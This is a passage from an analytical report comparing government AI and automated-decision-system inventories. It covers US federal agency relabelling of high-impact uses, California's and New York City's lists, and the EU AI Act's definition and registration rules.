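Das and colleagues matched 1,332 pairs of entries between the 2024 and 2025 files and compared them to find out how agencies had relabelled their uses. The comparison's reliability depends on how they made the matches.

The matching started with the easy cases. A program found 1,126 pairs with the same title, ignoring capitals, punctuation and the term "AI". It matched another 18 by also comparing the bureau, which helped where several uses shared a title. In 18 more pairs, one long title began with the whole of the other, usually a sign that an agency had added something at the end.

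For the remaining entries, the program compared every possible pair within an agency and gave each pair a score:

S = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

Each part measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, so the title counts for almost three quarters of the result. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, then chose the best set of one-to-one pairs. The first author reviewed pairs that scored at least 0.48 and had similar enough titles or descriptions, and he accepted 170 of the 186. One accepted pair was "Taxpayer 90" and "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)", which scored 0.51 although their descriptions had nothing in common. He rejected the pair "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool", which scored 0.48.

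Most of the resulting pairs were matched by identical titles, so they are probably a reliable sample of uses that kept their names. They are much weaker evidence about uses that an agency renamed, split or merged, which might happen when it reviews a contested tool. The true rate of relabelling could therefore be higher or lower than the rate among the pairs.

### Where the riskiest uses went

In 2024 agencies had marked 272 of the paired uses as affecting rights, safety or both. By 2025, 228 were high-impact and 44 were not:

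| 2024 label | Uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but not | Not high-impact | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or other | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Most uses that affected both rights and safety kept the top label, but nearly a quarter of those that affected only rights lost it. Agencies moved only 13 uses in the other direction, from neither category to high-impact.

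Some of the 44 changes may well have been corrections. Agencies had filed the 2024 list under new rules, and an official who had been cautious that year could reasonably have reconsidered. But readers usually cannot tell which changes were corrections. Of the 28 uses that went straight to "not high-impact", 18 came with no explanation, including all of those from Veterans Affairs. The rules did not require an explanation, although this was the largest change of label an agency could make.

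Agencies did have to give a reason for using the middle label, and 109 of its 110 entries included one, but Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among them. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, repeating the definition and denying that the output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. One of the 32 was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial tool. The department described the tool's outputs in identical words in 2024 and 2025, yet changed its label from rights-impacting to the middle one. In 2024 it had left the question about an impact assessment blank for this tool, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer it.

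A shared sentence does not prove that the decisions were wrong. Many of the 32 could be tools that officers consult before doing their own work, and one reason could fit them all. But the sentence doesn't describe how officers use each tool, which a reader would need to know to judge that. Other agencies did describe the use, such as Customs and Border Protection, which explained that its facial matching for airline check-in was optional for travellers. Several Energy Department entries stated that the department had not yet determined the impact, which is a reason to postpone a label but not to choose one.

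Only 16 of the 110 entries match a use that was rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, although their label suggests a downgrade. Another 44 match uses that had been in neither category, so the middle label meant more scrutiny for those.

Two parts of the Justice Department classified the same tool differently. PATTERN scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, and the department's two entries for it in 2024 were both labelled rights-impacting. In 2025 the Office of Justice Programs labelled it high-impact and the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not, though both entries described the output as a recidivism risk score. Each entry covers a use, so two labels for one system can be correct if the offices use it differently. But the Bureau, which did not apply the high-impact label, runs the prisons. Veterans Affairs also gave different labels to two lines of ultrasound scanner. Both were labelled rights-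 and safety-impacting in 2024 and had the same stated output in 2025, but only one was labelled high-impact that year, and the department did not explain the difference.

### Answers that disappeared

Agencies also changed what they disclosed about uses that stayed on the list. Das and colleagues compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, to avoid blaming an agency for a change in the form. The results depended heavily on the agency. For four such questions, Justice supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared.

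The Justice Department was one of five agencies whose inventories GAO found complete when the form had only a few required items. On the much longer 2024 form, it left the question about personal information blank for every use where an answer was required. In 2025 it answered the question for all of them. Veterans Affairs answered it for nearly all its uses in 2024 but left it blank for all 159 in 2025.

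One of those 159 was the department's Care Assessment Needs Score. Its 2024 entry listed the data used for the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results and social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as factors in the model. In the 2025 entry, the questions about data, demographic factors and personal information were left blank. Nothing in the 2025 entry suggests that the model had changed.

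Blanks were common in the entries for high-impact uses, where safeguards matter most. Agencies did not describe the potential impacts of 102 deployed high-impact uses, 45% of the total, and 94 of the 102 belonged to Veterans Affairs. Agencies reported established operator training for only 18% of high-impact uses. The Justice Department answered that training was in progress for all of its uses.

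Rewording an entry can also remove information. ICE used a tool called Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely a person in immigration proceedings was to abscond. In 2024 Homeland Security listed false positives and bias as risks of the tool. In 2025 it listed only false positives and dropped country of origin from the demographic factors. It also said in 2024 that there was an established process for contesting a score, but in 2025 it said the law precludes an appeal. The department did not explain any of these changes.

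In 2024, OMB asked agencies whether each rights- or safety-impacting AI could act without direct human involvement, and they answered no in more than 60% of cases. OMB dropped the question for 2025, so the newer list no longer records this information systematically.

Das and colleagues studied what agencies wrote about their AI, so a blank answer does not mean that an agency lacks a safeguard. Friedler made the same point to FedScoop about Veterans Affairs, though she said the missing detail gave her "a lot less confidence" in the department's care. The close reading covered only uses with the top two labels or their 2024 equivalents, which leaves out most of the list. Some comparisons also rest on few cases. Only 26 of the paired uses had to report on impact assessments in both years, and nine of those no longer had an answer in the second year.

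### Other federal disclosures

Agencies also disclose information about their software under older laws, which might help fill gaps in the inventory. According to Das and colleagues, *Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (2026), by Emma Lurie, Friedler and colleagues, compared the inventory with two types of these disclosures. One is the system-of-records notice, which an agency publishes when it keeps files it can look up by a person's name or number. The other is the information collection request, which an agency sends to OMB before it asks the public a set of questions.

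Neither depends on a definition of AI. An agency has to publish a notice about its benefit records whether or not a fraud model uses them, and one notice may cover records that several tools use. Lurie and colleagues found that systems were hard to follow from one source to another because disclosures varied in how much they covered. The lack of permanent identifiers and the yearly reporting cycle made this harder. Like Das and colleagues, they had to match the 2024 and 2025 entries themselves.

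### Labels that changed around the April 2026 deadline

To meet the deadline of 3 April 2026, an agency with incomplete safeguards for a high-impact use could complete them, obtain a waiver, stop using the tool or decide that it was not high-impact after all. FedScoop reported that several agencies revised their lists around that date and that some removed the high-impact label. Das and colleagues note that Veterans Affairs later completed its answers for most of its high-impact uses and moved the rest to categories that did not require them. Many of the blanks they had counted were therefore paperwork that the agency had not yet finished.

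Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, did not publish its revised list until July. The revision filled in most of the missing information about safeguards but also changed labels, stages and dates, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

Customs and Border Protection moved an app called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity from high-impact to the middle label without giving a reason, and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had already supplied. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called this perhaps the most troubling entry, because the agency had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". The department did justify downgrading a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, saying that officers use it as an advanced search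 and that its output is not a principal basis for any decision.

ICE kept the label on its licence plate reader but moved the tool back to the pilot stage, although the department gives September 2025 as the date it became operational. High-impact pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration. ICE also removed its answers about safeguards for the tool, all of which had been "in-progress".

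Some changes made the list more accurate. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it marked the appeal process as not applicable. ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but later disclosed that the tool had been running since June 2025.

The department retired four uses, including Hurricane Score and the résumé screener. It also deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant in use since December 2024, without explanation, although OMB requires agencies to keep a retired use on the list for another year.

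Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, praised the department for updating its list midyear. He also asked what had happened between April and July to the high-impact tools that had no safeguards on record. The department did not reply to FedScoop before the article was published. The April version of OMB's combined file still lists Hurricane Score as a high-impact use.

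## California and New York City: lists of automated decision systems

An automated decision system is software that makes or supports decisions about people, whether or not it uses AI. Listing these systems should avoid most of the argument about what AI is, because officials can ask what the software does to people rather than how it works. California and New York City both tried this. California's first list, published in January 2025, had no entries, and its second had six systems in use. A New York City task force spent 18 months without agreeing on what to count. The city now publishes a yearly list, which reached 86 tools for 2025.

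### California's definition

California's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires the state's Department of Technology to compile an inventory of every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The law defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It must produce "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion and "materially impacts natural persons". The system is high-risk if the decisions it assists or replaces have "a legal or similarly significant effect", such as those on access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

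This wording covers statistical modelling, so both of Poretschkin's credit scorecards would qualify. It also covers systems that only assist a decision, whereas the federal "high-impact" test covers only those whose output is a principal basis for the decision.

The law also excludes spam filters, calculators, databases and any "other compilation of data". The University of California, the Legislature, the courts and most boards do not have to report. Local governments and school districts do not have to report either, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out, so the list leaves out most policing.

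### A survey that found nothing

The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) describes the first inventory, for which the department emailed instructions to the technology chiefs of 204 agencies, printed the legal definition on the form and sent weekly reminders. Of the 198 agencies that replied, none reported a high-risk system.

Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, later obtained the data through a public records request. Their CalMatters opinion piece, *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to* (2026), describes one spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" and a "no" for each agency. Read literally, the heading means the agencies denied using any automated decision system, high-risk or not, though it may just be shorthand.

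Two departments that answered the survey had systems that reporters already knew about and that seemed to belong on the list. According to CalMatters, the corrections department gives most prisoners a score for their risk of reoffending, and one of its tools is COMPAS, which earlier reporting had found to be racially biased. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters. Between Christmas and New Year in 2020, the department paused payments to 1.1 million people, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate.

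The evidence against the survey's count of zero is stronger for prisons than for benefits. The survey covered systems used within the past year, so the employment department's use of scores in 2020 does not prove the count wrong, and the department refused to tell reporters whether it still used them. But the corrections department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

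Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that his department did not know which algorithms agencies were using and relied on the agencies to report accurately. He said it was up to the agencies to decide whether the prison and unemployment systems qualified.

An agency inclined to answer no could find support in several of the law's words. One is "discretionary". Prisoners who get the top score of 5 on another corrections tool, the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), cannot join the state's community reentry programmes, and an official could argue that this fixed rule leaves no discretion for the score to assist. An agency could also treat the six areas listed after "including" as a complete list, which would leave out unemployment benefits, although the word normally introduces examples. "Materially" and "significant" also leave room for judgment. The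 2025 report does not give the agencies' reasons, so readers cannot tell which interpretation an agency chose, or whether it studied the wording.

The count of zero was also hard to reconcile with legislative staff's estimate that a separate bill, requiring agencies to assess the risks of algorithms used for "consequential" decisions, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat could not fully explain the difference, but suggested that agencies might have been considering future systems. That explains only a little of it, because the inventory law also covers proposed systems.

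### From none to six

The second inventory came out in June 2026. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) has eight entries, six of them for systems in use:

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Scores prisoners' needs to help choose rehabilitation programmes |
| CSRA | Corrections | Predicts the chance of a felony arrest within three years of release |
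| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's essay |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment Development | Sorts unemployment claims by fraud risk |

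The other two are a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and a chatbot for screening job applications that the university tried and dropped.

The total would differ under federal rules. The parole system contains two calculations, one for violations and one for ending parole, and a federal agency would probably list them as two uses. Or it might leave both out, because they appear to apply fixed rules to ratings and scores, and the federal definition excludes software that follows only human-defined rules.

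The entries contain some useful detail. For example, a prisoner who disputes an automated CSRA score must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record, because the corrections department cannot change the score.

The department said it found more systems because it had examined the answers more thoroughly and met with agencies, KPBS reported. It surveyed 182 agencies, fewer than before, mainly because it now counted California State University once instead of campus by campus. But the interviews could not add a system that an agency had left out, because the department interviewed only the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Ten had done so, and six of them withdrew everything they had reported, seven systems in all. Something else led the corrections department to change its answer. Clearer instructions and the press coverage may have helped.

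Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. They included two traffic research tools, a cybersecurity service and a camera system with its automated features switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation's case is harder to judge. It withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", saying the system used only compilations of data, although the law's definition covers both data analytics and statistical modelling. The Department of Technology agreed with every withdrawal, but under what it calls a "federated" model each agency makes the final decision about its own systems.

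The department also applied the law inconsistently. Its report limits coverage to the six areas and gives tax systems as an example of what falls outside them. Yet the department accepted the unemployment fraud system under a category that the employment department had invented. A tax agency with a similar fraud score could reasonably conclude that it need not report.

Copeland and Glaberson name two systems that are still missing. One is an assessment system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people. The other is a model that predicts health risks and underuse of services among patients on Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes. Health care is one of the six areas the law covers, and neither system is among the seven withdrawals, so the count of six systems is probably too low as well. Copeland and Glaberson add that the state has no process to verify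 answers and no penalty for wrong ones.

KPBS also noted that the list left out the state's generative AI projects, such as Poppy, an assistant that helps state employees draft documents. This is consistent with the law, since drafting a document does not usually involve making a decision about a person.

### New York City's task force

New York City came close to requiring a list in 2017. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a history by critics of the process, describes how the proposal shrank. In August 2017 James Vacca, a city council member, introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of their automated systems. A draft that autumn would have made the mayor publish a list of the systems and their purposes. By December negotiators had removed every disclosure requirement, leaving only a task force to make recommendations. The council passed the bill 47 to 0, and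 it became Local Law 49 of 2018.

In May 2018 the mayor appointed city officials, academics and advocates to the task force. They spent much of the following autumn and winter trying to define an automated decision system. In April 2019 the chairs told the council that the group had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any city system, and that the city did not plan to produce a list. According to testimony by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, members confirmed at a public forum later that month that they still had no list (*Automated Decision System Task Force*, 2019).

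The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force eventually reviewed four examples, one each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, according to its final report (2019). Its members never agreed on a replacement for the law's definition.

### The spreadsheet objection

Local Law 49 defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions". The task force's report argues that this definition could cover almost any office software. An employee who adds up figures with a spreadsheet formula and looks at the total has arguably used an automated decision system. Some members feared that such a broad definition would distract the city from the tools the law was meant for and make the recommendations unworkable, while others feared that a narrower one would leave out important tools.

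Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that a tool's purpose should decide whether it counts. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes her as saying that spreadsheets "could qualify", and gives its own example of an Excel formula that weights the factors deciding who gets a government benefit. Such a formula could affect a family far more than a sophisticated model that forecasts traffic.

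The objection is correct about the sentence the task force quoted, but the law also contained a narrower term. An "agency automated decision system" had to help make decisions about rules, policies or actions "that impact the public", and most of the recommendations the law required concerned only those systems. The narrower term would cover the benefits formula but not a spreadsheet that adds up an office's stationery orders. A practical problem remains, because a city has many spreadsheets that affect the public slightly. A threshold for the size of the effect could exclude them. The task force recommended ranking systems by priority and listed factors to consider, including the nature and size of a system's potential effects, but it left the working guidelines to a proposed central body.

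The lack of a list made it harder to settle the definition. Some members thought it was difficult to choose examples under such a broad definition, while others wanted examples before making recommendations. In April 2019, the AI Now Institute worked around the lack of a list by publishing a chart of known systems, drawn from press reports and public documents.

### Local Law 35 and its counts

When the task force reported in November 2019, Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. The officer's first directory, which Thamkittikasem introduced in *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting*, covered "high-priority" tools in use in 2020. The council then passed a law requiring yearly reporting.

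The New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022) covers "algorithmic tools", meaning technology that comes from machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or similar methods. A tool counts if it helps make decisions that materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests. Agencies must report every such tool they used at least once during the year, unless disclosure would break the law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation.

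The council accepted the spreadsheet objection and listed spreadsheets among the exclusions, along with calculators and spellcheckers. But the exclusion is ambiguous because it ends with the condition that the tools do "not materially affect" the public's rights or interests. If that condition applies to the whole list, a spreadsheet used to decide benefits could still count. If it applies only to the last item, internal management tools, every spreadsheet is excluded. Either way, a tool counts only if it also uses one of the listed methods, and a spreadsheet with only plain formulas might not.

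The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) gives the totals so far:

| Year | Tools | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

Seven agencies that had no tools on the 2024 list account for 15 of the 31 tools added in 2025. Some of the other additions are certainly new tools, such as the model that the children's services agency began using in February 2025 to identify families who may need more support. For the rest, the totals do not distinguish new tools from tools reported late.

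The rules have also widened. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025) explains that the office clarified its guidance for 2024, so that any tool that creates or edits information for the public counts as having a material impact. That brought in software such as Adobe Express, which the Commission on Racial Equity used to make images for social media.

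The health department has the most entries, 17 for 2025, compared with three for the police. Each program counts as a tool, so one laboratory process can add several entries. The department's 2024 entries, for example, include separate programs for successive steps in analysing genetic sequences, including one that helps track COVID-19 variants in wastewater. Its higher count therefore does not mean that it automates more decisions about people.

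The children's services agency has a more consequential entry, a model that ranks about 50,000 investigations a year by the risk of severe harm to a child. Reviewers use the ranking to choose about 3,000 cases for an extra check. The agency first used the model in May 2018, the month the mayor appointed the task force. The agency had a seat on the task force, but its model was not among the four examples that members reviewed.

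Of the 58 agencies that took part for 2025, 39 reported no tools. At a council hearing, recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024), city official Alex Foard said that agency compliance had been 100% in all four years. That figure can show that agencies responded, but not that their answers were complete. Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez asked why the reports no longer gave the number of tools "identified" beside the number "reported", as they had before 2023. Foard attributed the change to the switch from the mayor's order to the new law. The number identified would have given readers some idea of how many tools agencies had considered and left off.

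In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of AI governance at the city's children's services, education, police and buildings agencies. He found that the Office of Technology and Innovation had not finished the work it took over from the algorithms officer. The city still lacked guidelines for the fair and responsible use of AI, and a way to handle complaints from people whom an agency's tools might have harmed. His 2025 audit of state agencies found that New York State's own guidance on AI was inadequate too. The city's list has grown since the first audit, but the buildings department reported no tools for 2024 or 2025.

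## The EU AI Act: what is an AI system and which ones must be registered

The European Union's AI Act will create a list with a narrower purpose than the American ones. Companies and public bodies will register only systems built for certain sensitive purposes, such as scoring loan applicants or screening job candidates, in a central database run by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission has not opened the database yet, so there is no count, but the Act already settles most of what a count could include. A system belongs in the database if it meets the Act's definition of an AI system and its maker intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III.

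### The seven elements of the definition

The definition is in Article 3(1), which takes its wording from the OECD and has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act also instructs the Commission to explain how to apply it. In the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), whose final version dates from 29 July, officials divide the sentence into seven elements. Most of them keep out very little:

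| Element | How the Commission reads it | What it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, even a quantum computer | No software |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Works with some independence from people | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
| May exhibit adaptiveness | Can go on learning in use, but need not | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that a developer wrote down, or that arise from data or use | Almost nothing |
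| Infers how to generate outputs | Learns from data, or reasons from knowledge that people encoded | Most ordinary software |
| Produces outputs | Makes predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Very little |
| Can influence its surroundings | Affects physical objects, data flows or other software | Very little |

The Commission requires an AI system to have some autonomy, but not much. A program that needs someone to type in every input still has enough autonomy if it works out the result by itself. An expert system that recommends a course of action has enough for the same reason. The requirement excludes only tools that depend on people at every step, so it rules out few programs that an official would consider listing.

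Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptiveness is optional. A model that its maker froze at release counts just as much as one that keeps learning. A company therefore cannot keep a system out of the database by switching off its learning. This matters particularly for credit scores, because a lender usually wants the same application to get the same result from one month to the next.

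Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on inference. The Commission applies the words "infers how" to the phase when developers build the system, as the OECD's 2024 memorandum also did. So an official has to ask how the system got its method of turning inputs into outputs. The Act's preamble names two approaches that count. In machine learning, a program derives the method from data. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, specialists encode facts and rules, and the system draws its own conclusions from them.

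### What the Commission includes and excludes

The machine-learning examples in the Commission's guidelines are mostly uncontroversial. They include spam filters and fraud detectors that learn from labelled cases, programs that group chemical compounds in the search for new drugs, and robot arms that learn to grasp objects by trial and error.

It also includes expert systems, which US agencies can probably leave off their inventories. Its example is early programs for medical diagnosis, which reason from a patient's symptoms using knowledge that doctors supplied. The EU's legislators have since backed the Commission's view. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added a set of codes for the organisations that check AI systems before sale. One code covers expert and knowledge-based systems, along with AI based on search and optimisation.

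The exclusions come from a line in the preamble that separates AI from "simpler traditional software systems". The Commission describes four groups:

- **Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions, with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples are a database search for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet and a chart of sales by region.
- **Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb that find a good enough answer quickly. The example is a chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions with a formula.
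- **Simple prediction** covers programs that do little more than forecast an average, such as one that expects tomorrow to be as warm as last week was.
- **Systems for improving mathematical optimisation** use machine learning to speed up an established calculation, as when a learned component stands in for part of a weather simulation.

Some programs fit both lists. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is searching, and the Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make a system AI. Deep Blue, which the OECD uses as a comparison for knowledge-based AI, was such a program. The Commission also counts early medical expert systems as AI, but later in the same document it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

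The rule on simple prediction excludes every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", so a system's status can depend on how well a cruder method would have done the same job. If a shop trains a neural network to forecast sales and its forecasts are no better than last month's average, then, read literally, the rule means the network is not an AI system. The shop would not know this until it had tried both methods, and the answer could change with the next season's data. The Commission probably did not intend the rule to go that far, since all its examples are averages or something close to them.

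The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that an exhaustive list of what counts as an AI system is impossible. It warns against applying the definition mechanically and asks for an assessment of each system's architecture and functions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Two officials could therefore both cite the guidelines and still classify the same chess program or diagnostic tool differently.

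### A credit score built by logistic regression

In the disputed sentence, in paragraph 42, the European Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", and gives linear and logistic regression as examples. Both are standard tools for scoring people, so a bank that reads the sentence as excluding these methods can treat its credit score as ordinary software.

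That reading determines whether a bank's credit score must be registered. Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. The Act exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk rules, but never one that profiles people, and a score that predicts from someone's finances whether they will repay is a clear case of profiling. The score therefore belongs in the database as a high-risk system, unless it falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system.

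The Commission argues that some systems can infer only in a narrow way and may fall outside the definition because they have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously. It says that regression models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use can be a sign of this.

Each step of that argument conflicts with another part of the guidelines. The Commission defines basic data processing as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, but a program that fits a logistic regression learns from past loans marked as repaid or defaulted. The Commission describes supervised learning, its leading example of an AI technique, in almost the same terms. The remark about adjusting output autonomously sounds like adaptiveness, which the Commission had just called optional. Long use doesn't distinguish the excluded systems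 either, since the early expert systems that the Commission includes are also decades old.

Paragraph 42 also fits poorly with the purpose of Annex III. The legislators listed credit scoring because a low score can keep someone from getting a loan or a home, and this is true whether the lender used a regression or a neural network. Many banks use regression, so excluding it could leave out a large share of the scores the legislators meant to cover. It would also give lenders a reason to choose regression that has nothing to do with accuracy or fairness.

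There is an argument for placing fewer technical requirements on a bank's regression score, but it is a weak argument for leaving the score out of a public database, because registering it takes the bank little work. The legislators describe the risks that the Act addresses as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. A scorecard that fits on one printed page behaves predictably, and an applicant can see which facts lowered her score. But the weights come from past lending, so the score can be biased if the bank's earlier decisions were.

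On a narrower reading, the paragraph mentions regression only as an example of an established method, and the Commission excludes programs that make such methods run faster. A score that a bank produces by regression would then still be AI, which would avoid most of the trouble. This is the better reading because the paragraph's heading refers to systems that improve mathematical optimisation, and its other examples, weather models and a satellite network that allocates bandwidth, don't make judgments about people. However, Peljto and colleagues took the paragraph as excluding regression itself, and Poretschkin found that it could support either view.

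Until a court rules, paragraph 42 mainly helps lenders who would rather not register. Two banks could use identical scorecards, and one could register its card in the database while the other cited paragraph 42 and did not. The loophole is limited, though, because a bank would struggle to argue that it had used only regression if its card resembled Poretschkin's first scorecard, which used a decision tree to draw the income brackets before regression set the points. Banks also keep inventories of their models for financial supervisors, under rules that do not depend on the AI Act's definition.

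### Who registers what

Annex III lists specific uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. For example, it includes systems that rank applicants for university places but not systems that draw up timetables.

The Commission has to set up the database together with the member states, under the provision reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*. Most of the duty to register falls on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. The official text of the European Commission's *Article 49* requires three kinds of entry:

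| Entry | Who files it | Information required |
|---|---|---|
| A high-risk system with an Annex III use | The provider | Purpose, data and operating logic, status, countries, declaration that it meets the rules, instructions for use |
| A system with an Annex III use that the provider considers not high-risk | The provider | Purpose, status, the exemption claimed |
| A public body's use of a high-risk system | The public body | Link to the provider's entry, summaries of its impact assessments |

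The database therefore counts both systems, which providers register, and uses, which public bodies register. If forty banks buy the same credit-scoring system from one company, the database gains one entry, which doesn't show how many banks use the system. If each bank builds its own, the database gains forty. If forty public authorities buy the same tool for deciding on benefits, it gains forty-one, one from the provider and one from each authority. The total number of entries doesn't measure how many systems there are or how widely organisations use them.

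The difference between public and private users also affects what a borrower can find out. The commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* points out that any organisation that uses a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness must first assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Public bodies must enter a summary of that assessment in the database. Banks do not register their use of a score, so their summaries will not appear there.

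Several groups of systems will be missing from the public part of the EU database. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, becomes high-risk under a separate part of the Act, and Article 49 does not require those systems to be registered. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure, such as one that helps control an electricity grid, go on national lists instead. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

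The restricted section also holds less information than the public one. For a police system, the provider leaves out the description of the data and operating logic, the certificate and the instructions for use. A police force that registers its use of a system does not supply summaries of its impact assessments. These systems include some of the most intrusive covered by the Act, but the European Commission and the national authorities will have to ask for the missing details separately.

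The database can't be used to measure how much AI there is in Europe. When preparing its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. These will normally include a company's meeting transcriber or sales forecast. US agencies are asked to report such tools in their inventory, at least as one of the common tasks, so comparing the two totals would mostly show how the rules differ.

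### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can decide that its system, despite having an Annex III use, is not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
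- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing a person's assessment. A school might use such a system to check whether a teacher's marks had drifted.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing the files.

"Materially influencing" is a stricter test than the American "principal basis". A fraud score that counted as one factor among several could escape the US label, but it would still influence the decision. The Act goes further by barring exemptions for systems that profile people. This rules out exemptions for most scores about individuals, however little weight staff say they give them, and leaves the exemption mainly to clerical tools. The provider still decides for itself whether its system is exempt, before any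 authority has looked at it.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on these classifications by 2 February 2026, with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. The Commission missed the deadline, and a spokesperson said it needed time to take in comments, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Law firms had already complained about the wait. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act High-Risk Systems* says one of the main criticisms of the Act was that companies had to comply with rather vague rules, with little guidance and in very little time.

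The draft came out on 19 May 2026 in three parts, covering general principles, regulated products and Annex III. The Commission opened it to comments until 23 June, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026). The timeline in Arendt's *AI Act* gives 23 July as the closing date, possibly after an extension, and lists no final version. Providers who want to rely on the exemption have only the draft to go by, and the Commission can still change it.

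### The 2026 amendment

An exempt system must still be registered in the database. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of changes known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, one of which would have ended this requirement. The Commission publicly described the change as reducing the burden for tasks that are not high-risk.

Exempt systems must be registered because the provider alone decides whether its system is exempt. Without registration, neither the public nor a supervisor would know that it had done so. Outsiders could not tell a company that had wrongly exempted a recruitment tool from one that had no such tool. They know about the systems that California's agencies withdrew only because the state reported them.

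The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected the proposal but agreed to simplify the registration form, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The legislators deleted two of the nine items that providers of exempt systems had to supply. In the preamble to the amendment, the European Union calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

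The European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the official list of what each entry must contain, marks the two items as deleted. A comparison with the old text, such as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026), shows that they were the list of member states where the system was available and a short summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk.

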